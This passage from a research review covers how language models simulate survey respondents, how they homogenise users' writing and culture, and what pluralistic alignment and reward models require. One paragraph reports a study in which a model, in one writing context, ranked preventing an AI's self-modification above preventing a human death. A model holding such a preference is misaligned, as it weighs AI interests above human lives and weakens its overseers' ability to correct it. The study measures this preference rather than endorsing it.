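*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested this tendency on social and political attitudes. The study simulated 14,000 people based on respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each simulated person was described by 31 facts, including country, age, income difficulties and the respondent's own ratings of 21 values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as these people, on topics such as trust, immigration and religion.

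Suchecki and Florès used regression to estimate the typical answer for each description. They also calculated how much variation in the answers the description explained:

explained variation = R² × (variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers).

R² is the share of a source's own variation that the 31 facts predict. Multiplying R² by the ratio of variances puts people and models on the same scale.

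| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the description | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the typical answer | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Effective number of independent patterns in the 15 answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

A description of a person determined the models' answers two to three times as strongly as it determined real people's answers. The models followed the typical answer more closely than real people do, but their answers correlated with those of the person described at only 0.28 and 0.26. A regression fitted to other respondents' answers reached a correlation of 0.44.

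Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly did not restore the missing individuality, since its answers varied only 12% as much as real people's do after accounting for the description. The model also relied heavily on facts that resembled the question. On whether children should learn obedience, for example, the person's rating of "doing what is told and following rules" accounted for 67% of the predictable variation. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts for each question, the description's effect fell by about half. The model gave more weight to some of the remaining facts instead of answering in a more varied, human way.

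The models exaggerated only some differences. Gemini doubled the predictable differences in social trust but shrank those in political interest to about a quarter of their real size. A fixed correction for exaggeration would therefore make some answers worse.

More detail about the person may not solve the problem either. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies that gave models rich information about individuals. The average correlation between the models' answers and the real people's answers was still about 0.2. Users can state their tastes directly, which should be more useful than their age or income, but a model may not apply the information. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's album test, the model ignored the user's liking for Eminem.

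### Where simulations match surveys

The evidence for simulation comes mainly from group averages. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes work by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election study. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, on a measure designed for yes-or-no answers. John Horton found that models reproduced the general results of several economic experiments, including one on hiring under a minimum wage. In a study of laptops, GPT-3.5's valuations of extra storage and memory were 64% to 90% of what people would pay.

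How researchers collect the answers may also matter. Suchecki and Florès describe a method that Maier and colleagues developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes a free response to a product, and a program converts it to a rating by comparing its embedding with those of reference statements. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, the method ranked products by purchase intent about 90% as reliably as repeating the human survey would. This is an impressive result for consumer preferences, but a ranking of products doesn't show which customers prefer which product.

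The distinction between matching a group's average and predicting each person's answers reconciles much of the conflicting evidence. If 60% of professors like jazz, a simulation can get the average right while getting many individual professors wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore compares models with a simple predictor that uses only the real answers of people with the same demographics. Without such a baseline, an individual accuracy score means little, because demographics alone predict some answers.

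Large comparisons from 2026 are less favourable. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal, the same two errors as in the music survey. Smith's companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), reports that simulations are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with an American election survey and found that they performed poorly on subgroups and were severely sensitive to the wording of prompts.

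Models may have succeeded in some cases because the questions were familiar. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared models with 1,500 American adults. The models could approximate answers to the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones. The music researchers suggest that models simulate politics better than taste because people discuss political opinions more explicitly. However, in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff compared models with 2,000 adults and found that the models failed on both political and non-political questions. Both reports come from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents, though Pew's results are consistent with theirs.

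*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that a copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of each answer and the links between answers, outperformed the best of 37 language models. A copula needs real survey data, so it can't replace a survey that nobody has conducted. Suchecki and Florès recommend using simulations to test questionnaires, explore ideas and compare broad groups, but not to stand in for individuals.

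### Preferences that change with the writing task

Models can change their stated preferences even when nobody describes a person to them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4 and two Llama models. Each model chose between two options while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog, or when asked the question without a writing task.

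In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on four subjective qualities, such as which country has cooler people, and two factual ones, democracy and life expectancy. They compared the models' choices between each pair of contexts and found a significant difference in 37% of 300 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context also produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

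All five models ranked Global South countries higher for a video blog than they did on average across contexts, and Global North countries higher for the bare question. The gap between the two groups moved by an average of 1.9 places out of 15 on subjective qualities, but only 0.4 on factual ones.

In a second experiment, models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money or preventing an AI from being shut down. The overall ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues gave each outcome a utility, a score for how strongly the model preferred it, and used the ratio of two utilities as an exchange rate. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6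 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when given only the question.

Trhlik and colleagues call the effects "structured, not stochastic", meaning that random instability is not the main cause. Some of the variation could be useful flexibility. People also describe a country differently in a school essay and a video, and a model may be adjusting to what each audience expects. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate such adjustments from changes in the model's own preferences. But a writing format is a poor reason to change an answer about life expectancy or the relative value of a life, and no user had asked for either change.

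This sensitivity also does not show that a model can adopt a particular person's taste. The model's choices would have to move towards those of the person it is writing for, and the study had no human choices to compare them with. The shared movement towards the Global South in video blogs suggests that models may have a different shared default for each kind of writing. Most studies of default taste use a bare question, which reveals only one of these defaults. A bare question also tends to make models more formal. Their reasoning contained about twice as many clichés for bare questions and news articles as for Reddit posts and video blogs.

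## What AI assistance does to users' writing and culture

A model's default can enter a person's work when they accept a suggested phrase, develop a suggested idea or have the model rewrite a finished draft. People keep only some of what a model offers, so agreement among models doesn't carry over fully to the people who use them.

### Near and distant groups under the same pull

An invented model shows what partial acceptance can do. Suppose that every writer's style has a position x on a scale, and that a writing tool moves each text a fraction w of the way towards a common point c:

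new position = (1 − w)x + wc.

The distance between any two texts is multiplied by 1 − w. Variance depends on squared distances, so it is multiplied by (1 − w)². At w = 0.1, the variance falls by 19%.

If an AI tool moves every text a tenth of the way toward a common point, texts that start further away move more. Writing from a group 2 units away moves 0.2 units, and writing from a group 10 units away moves 1 unit. Equal use of the same tool can therefore change a distant culture more than a nearby one. Writers in India probably start further from the common point than writers in the United States, because models have an Anglophone default in free writing.

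But people can resist the pull. If the distant group rejected so many suggestions that its w was 0.02, it too would move only 0.2 units.

The effect also depends on whether the tool changes writers' own style. If they return to that style before each new text, the variance stays 19% lower while they use the tool and recovers when they stop. But if each text became its writer's new starting point, the reduction would compound to 88% after ten texts.

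### Suggestions for Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept each with a single key. The rest wrote unaided.

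The average embedding similarity between an Indian's and an American's text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The table shows the increase for each kind of pair, in standard deviations, compared with pairs in which neither writer had suggestions.

| Pair of writers | Who had suggestions | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two Indians | both | 0.26 |
| Two Americans | both | 0.33 |
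| An Indian and an American | both | 0.44 |
| An Indian and an American | only the Indian | 0.22 |
| An Indian and an American | only the American | 0.12 |

The last two rows give evidence about direction. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing than they brought American writing to unaided Indian writing. The pull model would produce this pattern if the common point lay between the two groups and nearer to the Americans. But the Indian participants also used the tool more, with suggestions supplying 53% of their text compared with 42% of the Americans'. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from a larger w rather than a greater distance.

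The evidence is also less certain than the test results suggest, because Agarwal and colleagues treated 6,960 comparisons between Indian and American texts as independent, although they all come from the same 118 people. They also did not test whether the two directions differ by more than chance.

In a second analysis, the researchers trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from, rather than comparing pairs. It was right for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the email task, which didn't involve food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them. Of the 65 assisted writers, 36 were Indian, so answering "Indian" every time would have scored 55%. The program could therefore hardly tell the assisted emails apart. Better grammar doesn't seem to be the main reason, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in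 both groups.

There is little evidence that the suggestions changed what Indians chose to write about. The tool's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 without. Five of those with suggestions and three of those without chose Christmas, which is almost the same share. An Indian public figure was the choice of 44% of those with suggestions and 54% of those without, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

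The way they described their choices seems to have changed more. One text about Diwali written without AI mentions worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. One written with AI describes lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", which could describe a festival almost anywhere. Agarwal and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the change but don't measure it.

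Participants also benefited from the suggestions, which cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Many people would gladly give up some local style in an email about leave to save a minute and a half.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The trade-off is less attractive in fiction, where readers care about originality. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) studied 293 people who wrote short stories. Some wrote alone, some could get one story idea from a language model, and some could get up to five. Each story was eight sentences long and each idea was three, according to Doshi and Hauser's later article *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

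*AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean overview of this research, reports a study in which 600 people rated stories written by others. Stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by unaided writers, and less creative writers gained about 10.7%.

The stories also became more alike. Similarity rose by 10.7% of the range found among unaided stories when writers could get one AI idea, and by 8.9% when they could get up to five. If unaided scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, for example, 10.7% of that range would be about 0.02. A reader would be unlikely to notice that difference between two stories, but an editor reading hundreds of submissions might.

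Each writer improves their own story by taking an idea from the model, but this can leave the editor with a less varied collection. Doshi, Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern in humorous caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

AI assistance doesn't have to make stories less diverse. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extended the experiment by having a model generate 300 plots while playing ten different characters. When writers saw these more varied plots, their stories did not become less diverse. This suggests that the original stories converged because the model's ideas were alike, not simply because people had help.

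### How large the effect is across studies

The most complete estimate comes from de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026). *Does generative AI make us think alike?* combines 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, so similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random similarity score from the AI group would be higher than one from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

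De Rooij and Biskjaer describe the effect as small and found no sign that publication bias explains it. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect is largest for tasks with a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when people have to list unusual uses for an object such as a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, and people may depend more on the model's suggestions to find one.

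Most of the studies used text tools, so the estimate may not apply to music. A few compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and these also show a small loss of variety. They are weaker evidence because they lacked random assignment.

However, another meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found small but consistent gains in creativity when people worked with AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer stress that a person's work can improve while becoming more like everyone else's.

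### What models remove when they edit

People give a model more control when they ask it to edit a draft than when they accept or reject its suggestions one at a time. In 2024, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues gave six models and 100 American crowdworkers the same 30 tasks (*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, 2025). Each model did every task 100 times.

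One task was to edit a note "to reflect proper grammar" when it contained Pittsburgh-area words such as "yinz" (plural "you"). Another was to make an email more professional when its signature included a quotation from the Quran.

| | Kept the regional words | Kept the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2 | 70% to 100% | always or almost always |
| Llama 3 | 6% | always or almost always |
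| Claude | 0% | 27% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0% | 0% |

Three of the models deleted words that most people would have kept, but the other three did not, so not all models share this default. The instruction also invites deletion, and about a quarter of the people deleted the words too.

Americans disagreed about whether "yinz" belongs in an edited note, but Gemini and Claude removed it 100 times out of 100. A writer from Pittsburgh using either model would have had to put the word back every time to keep it.

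Rewriting also removes less obvious traces of the writer. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Zhivar Sourati, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the kind of text. In the pull model, this corresponds to a w between 0.11 and 0.29.

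Rewriting mostly preserved the content. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, the original and rewritten texts had a meaning similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases. But programs that infer an author's personal characteristics from a text were, on average, six percentage points less accurate after rewriting. For instance, rewriting weakened the link between pronoun use and extraversion, though the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained.

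Some writers may welcome this. A job applicant, for example, might not want an employer to guess their age or personality from a letter. The loss matters more to a psychologist who uses language to detect illness, or to a reader who wants to recognise a friend's voice. In both experiments, nobody reviewed the model's version before it counted as final. Real users can undo changes, so their texts may keep more of their own style.

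### Opinions, and effects after the tool is gone

Research by Mor Naaman's group at Cornell suggests that AI writing tools can change writers' views as well as their text. Agarwal and colleagues describe an earlier study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with a model that favoured one opinion, and their own views shifted towards that opinion.

Liu (2026), in *AI与人*, a Chinese newspaper report on AI and cultural sameness, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed an autocomplete tool to favour or oppose social media. The tool affected what people wrote, and surveys several weeks later still found an effect on their opinions. Liu also mentions a lasting effect on views about the death penalty. A tool biased about social media is unlikely to have caused that, so the report has probably merged results from more than one experiment.

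Researchers deliberately gave these tools a consistent bias. An ordinary assistant's default is usually less one-sided and varies with the question, so it could affect opinions much less, though it could reach far more people. Nobody has yet shown in a similar experiment that an unintended default, such as a preference for self-expression over obedience, changes the values of people who write with the assistant.

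Some evidence suggests that creative habits persist too. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students completed creative tasks in a seven-day laboratory experiment, some with ChatGPT and some without. Those with ChatGPT performed better for five days. Their performance returned to its earlier level when they had to work without it on the seventh day and again 30 days after the experiment, but their ideas remained more alike than those of the other students.

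If this result holds, users lose the benefit when they stop using AI, but some of the similarity in their work remains. A plausible reason is that people remember the examples they have seen. Psychologists call this fixation, and de Rooij and Biskjaer point out that AI can show similar examples to millions of people at about the same time.

However, the 3,302 ideas came from only 61 students, so they can't be treated as independent observations. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence in the few studies that tested for it, but they call this evidence preliminary. It is too early to say whether writers return to their earlier habits or keep the tool's after they stop using it.

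### AI-favoured words in the news

Experiments can show that a tool caused a change, but only for a few people and tasks. Studies of published text cover far more writing, but it is much harder to tell from them what caused a trend.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first had to determine which words AI favours. For each language, he took up to 100,000 sentences from news published in 2020 and 2021, cut them in half, and had GPT-4.1 mini continue from the first half. He then compared the first twelve words of the model's continuation with those of the journalist's. A word's score is

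log(share of the model's continuations that contain it / share of the journalists' that do),

with a small correction so that words the journalists never used don't get an infinite score. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists', which gives a score of 5.75.

The model overused words with similar meanings in many languages. In 24 of the 34 languages, its 200 most overused words included verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight", and in 18 they included adjectives meaning "innovative".

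Juzek then tracked each language's 20 most overused words in published news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more frequent in 26 languages and less frequent in 8, with an average change of +15.1%. The frequency of words that the model and journalists had used equally often fell by an average of 4.5%. The overused words increased most in Romanian (89%) and German (71%), and increased by about 26% in English. They decreased by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese.

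The size of the result depends on the choice of 20 words; with the top 50, the average rise is 9.9%. Juzek also warns that the trend doesn't show that languages are becoming more alike overall. A word like "emphasize" can become more common without articles becoming more similar in other ways.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI trained before most of the later articles appeared, ranked words in much the same way as GPT-4.1 mini, with a correlation of 0.92. The newer model is therefore unlikely to have picked up most of the words on the list from journalists who had already begun to use them more.

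Other explanations are possible. Many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. The mix of news sites in the collection also changes from year to year, and Juzek didn't know which site each sentence came from. Even if the increase is real, journalists might be pasting in AI text, using AI to polish their own, or picking up words from other people's AI-assisted writing without using a model themselves, and word counts alone can't distinguish between these causes.

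The vocabulary is also partly specific to GPT. GPT's ranking of overused words correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but at only 0.46 with Gemini's. If a news agency switched from one company's model to another's, the words it overuses could change, and this list could miss AI influence that was still there.

### Scientific papers and college applications

Signs of AI use are clearer in scientific writing. According to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*, researchers estimated from unusual increases in certain words that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in one year. Liu describes a study of more than 400,000 papers in the Web of Science database, which found that authors published more after ChatGPT's release and that their papers became more similar in content and style.

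The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish one, because research topics also changed over those years. Many scientists began studying language models, for example, which would make their papers more alike even if they wrote every word themselves. To attribute the trend to AI assistance, researchers would need to know who used it and compare those authors with similar ones who didn't.

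Other results complicate the idea that science is simply becoming narrower:

- **Vocabulary.** Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* reports that the vocabulary of abstracts in three disciplines grew from about 8,000 words to about 12,000 within months of ChatGPT's arrival, after nine stable years.
- **Reading.** Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large preprint repositories. They found that language models help non-native English speakers and lead authors to a more diverse range of earlier work.
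- **Sources of ideas.** Yan and Ni, in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, found no corresponding growth in combinations of knowledge from different fields.

The last two findings may be compatible, because an author can find lesser-known papers without leaving their field. The growth in vocabulary is harder to reconcile with claims that AI makes all writing the same.

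In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues offer one way to reconcile these findings. They compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT, and propose that language models make wording more varied while making the underlying ideas more alike. Counting different words would then show growing diversity, while comparing ideas would show the opposite. Qiu and colleagues found a similar split when they compared models directly, as content was more similar across models than wording was.

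Applicants are particularly useful to study because they have a strong reason to stand out. But the before-and-after studies compare different periods, and colleges may have changed their questions or attracted different applicants in between. So these studies support the experiments but do not replace them.

### Writers who avoid sounding like AI

Liu reports that a growing number of people avoid words and sentence patterns that readers associate with AI. A writer who moves away from AI prose in this way, for example by deleting "delve", has a negative w in the pull model, at least for vocabulary.

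This could restore some variety, but it makes trends in word counts misleading. Juzek cites evidence that well-known AI words may become less common after public criticism while other words that models use often keep spreading. A fall in "delve" could mean that people use AI less, that they edit its output more carefully, or that newer models use a different word.

People who avoid AI-sounding prose may still keep the AI's ideas. Someone can remove an adjective that sounds like AI from a generated plan for public transport, but the plan will still be the one that other users received. Avoiding AI prose also takes confidence and command of the language. A novelist can cultivate an unusual style, while someone applying for a job in their third language may need the conventional one.

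### From single texts to whole cultures

Several researchers argue that small effects on individual texts could add up to a loss of cultural diversity. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarises an opinion piece in which Yalda Daryani, Dehghani and colleagues describe a feedback loop. In their account, models favour Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male perspectives. People publish text written with the models' help, developers train new models on that text, and the next generation of users receives an even narrower range of suggestions.

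People who never use AI could feel the effect too. Sourati told USC Dornsife that if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same because it would seem more credible or socially acceptable. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) extend the concern from language to reasoning, which they think collective intelligence depends on. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) adds that less variety could slow cultural evolution by leaving fewer variants to select and improve.

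Each step in the loop is plausible, and the experiments support the first one, but no study has followed a whole culture through the loop. The News Minute's *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation* relies on a study in which AI systems ran repeatedly without human intervention and produced generic content. In a culture, people choose which texts to keep, reject or imitate, and their choices could weaken or strengthen the loop.

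*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that AI can now carry out large parts of the creative process, so a person may contribute to only one stage. The older experiments, in which people wrote and the model helped, may understate the model's influence on the writing in such cases.

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) argues that much of the evidence that AI makes writing more alike comes from laboratories or from the first years of adoption, when users had little time to adjust. In markets that reward novelty, competition encourages variety by giving people a reason to avoid what everyone else produces. Suppose a river metaphor is worth 10 units of readers' attention, shared equally among the writers who use it, and a more unusual one is worth 4. If ten writers use the river, each gets 1 unit, and any of them could get 4 by switching.

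The argument applies better to advertising, fiction and art than to most everyday writing. People don't usually compete to write original leave requests, and an unusual condolence letter may work less well than a conventional one. Competition could therefore keep novels varied while ordinary letters become more alike.

Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, argues more broadly that cultures resist homogenisation. Liu reports that he points to the history of globalisation, in which the number of languages has fallen but new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. In his view, people want to be distinctive, especially when others might mistake their words for a machine's.

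AI assistance might help some smaller cultures. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), on the Hakka language, notes that it could increase the amount of writing in a minority language without much loss of variation. For a language with few written texts, a somewhat standardised text may be better than none. The paper also predicts that dialect and cultural markers will be lost if the AI favours dominant norms. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats the overall effect on cultural diversity as an open question, since models could also preserve present-day norms by reproducing them everywhere.

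Acerbi's argument is stronger for variety in general than for any particular tradition. Suppose again that w is 0.1 and that each text becomes its writer's new starting point. A group's variance then falls from 100 to 81 after one round. If its members' inventions add 19 each round, the variance stays at 100. But if those inventions go equally in all directions, the group's average still drifts towards the common point. An average that began 10 units away would be about 3.5 units away after ten rounds. The group would be as varied as before but much less distinct from its neighbours.

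## What pluralistic alignment requires and which remedies help

An assistant's answers can vary a good deal and still all suit the same people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. A model that only rewords the secular reply still fails the religious users.

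### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. For a question x, the window is

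W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x},

and the response has to cover all of it. The grieving user would get both kinds of comfort. A shared default leaves part of the window out, and because competing assistants leave out much the same part, a user who compares them may not notice the gap. Overton pluralism has its own costs. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, a window that is too wide creates false balance, and the answers are long. Few people want a survey of opinion when they ask for running shoes.

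A steerably pluralistic model takes a question and an attribute, such as a religion or a school of philosophy, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. If steering worked perfectly, a shared default would be only a starting point, but users would still have to know that it exists and describe what they want instead. This work falls mainly on people whose tastes are far from the default. Models also tend to exaggerate the descriptions they receive, as they did with the simulated music listeners.

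A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population prefers the secular reply, the model gives it 60% of the time. A model with a shared default fails this standard because it gives one answer far too often. Sorensen and colleagues measured the mismatch between models' and people's answers to survey questions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 in the base model to 0.51 in the assistant, and from American answers it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. These models are now old, but later studies of lost variety suggest the same pattern.

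A model whose answers match the distribution of views in a population is useful for simulating that population but much less useful for serving one person. Suppose 60% of users want a secular answer and 40% want a religious one. Always giving the secular answer suits 60% of users, while giving each answer in proportion to the split suits 52% on average. Religious users then get an answer that suits them 40% of the time instead of never, but secular users, who are more numerous, get one 60% of the time instead of always.

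A developer who calls a model pluralistic should therefore say which form they mean. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the claim needs a human reference, meaning the people whose judgements define success. These could be a whole population, a country or a smaller group. A model could match Brazil's average closely and still serve Brazilian evangelicals badly.

### How averaging erases a minority

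Ordinary preference training serves none of these aims well because it fits one reward to everybody. As with the two jokes that split raters 60/40, the trained model's odds of giving one reply over the other are the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the drift penalty. The table shows how often the trained model gives the secular reply if both replies were equally likely before training.

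| Raters who prefer the secular reply | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 57% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, the religious reply almost disappears, although 40% of raters wanted it. The raters made no mistakes, and nobody chose to override the minority. Sorensen and colleagues describe the problem as treating human variation as noise when it is information.

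They suggest estimating each rater's scores separately and then combining them by an explicit rule. One family of rules is

w = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where uᵢ is the score that rater i gives an answer and α sets how much inequality counts against it. At α = 0, w is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula itself breaks down, the rule uses the geometric mean. As α grows further, w approaches the lowest score. In this invented example, a third reply avoids religion at first and asks the user what would help.

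| Reply | Score from 60% of raters | Score from 40% of raters | α = 0 | α = 1 | Very large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Religious | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Asks first | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

The ordinary average selects the secular reply, while the other two rules select the one everybody finds acceptable. None of these rules is neutral. With a very large α, a single hostile rater can veto an answer, and every rule in the family relies on one person's 6 meaning the same as another's. Estimating individual raters' scores also takes far more data than fitting one average.

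### How well reward models track people

The calculation above assumes that the reward model measures the raters' average correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested this using 50 requests from Infinity-Chat. They collected 25 ratings of each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers, whereas preference datasets often have about three per item. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs they were split almost equally across every option on the scale.

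The researchers compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The scores correlated much less with the ratings among answers of similar quality and among those on which raters disagreed most.

Part of that fall is a statistical effect. Suppose that answers' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, that sampling only 25 raters adds an error of 0.2, and that a reward model has an error of 0.3. The correlation between the measured ratings and the model's scores is then about 0.80. If the true averages vary by only 0.2 and the errors stay the same, the correlation drops to about 0.39. The averages of contested answers also tend to vary less, because ratings spread across the scale tend to average out near the middle. The lower correlations therefore don't prove that reward models make larger errors on contested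 answers.

Small errors still harm training. If people rate two answers equally but a reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.41 higher, the effect is the same as a real 60/40 split in their preferences.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of creative writing in English and Chinese from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, found that reward models also miss differences that people agree on. The study used 1,800 pairs of texts, matched for length and free of obvious errors. In each pair, at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text by at least one point on a four-point scale of creative quality. Four standard reward models, which output a single number, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen general models acting as judges picked it 53.9% of the time.

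Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging about 65% across the two languages. The best of them reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The 52.7% figure for the four standard models is less reliable than it looks, because Nvidia built one of them for mathematics and two have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The study also required agreement among readers, so it can't show how reward models treat minority preferences. It does suggest that standard reward models may judge style poorly even where readers largely agree.

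### Why another provider may not help

Users who dislike one assistant's defaults can try another, which would be a reasonable remedy in most markets but fails when the assistants share those defaults. In their 2021 analysis of algorithmic monoculture in hiring, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show that two firms that adopt the same algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own staff, because the firms lose the benefit of independent judgements.

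Suppose each of five assistants has a 41% chance of suiting a given user. If their defaults were unrelated, 93% of users would find at least one that suited them (1 − 0.59⁵). If all five shared one default, only 41% would.

The 41% comes from a survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta. They showed everyday requests to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For the requests in the main analysis, people chose among a balanced reply, two replies at opposite ends of one axis of the World Values Survey map, and the usual reply of Llama 3.3 70B. In every country, people's preferences centred on the balanced reply but spread widely in all directions. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map.

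The 41% figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both axes. It ignores times when people chose the Llama reply, so it may understate how many are content with what assistants already write. The bias was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Sampling the same model repeatedly did not help much either. On average, a set of four answers included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Such sets from one model also worked much better as training data than ordinary answers from 21 models. A user who wants a different kind of reply may do better to ask the same assistant for alternatives than to try a second one.

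### Asking for variety

Asking a model for variety is the easiest remedy, but researchers disagree about how much it can help. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers need to change training, because users have to find and configure methods applied afterwards. When Jiang's team tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens designed to increase variety, most answers remained similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure is not evidence against the others. They also point out that human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity.

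They tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about time" on the same 15 models and 12 topics as before. One version asked for a "creative" metaphor, another asked the model to avoid clichés, and a third asked it to draw on an unexpected field. The fourth cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The last told it to consider what most language models would write and write something different.

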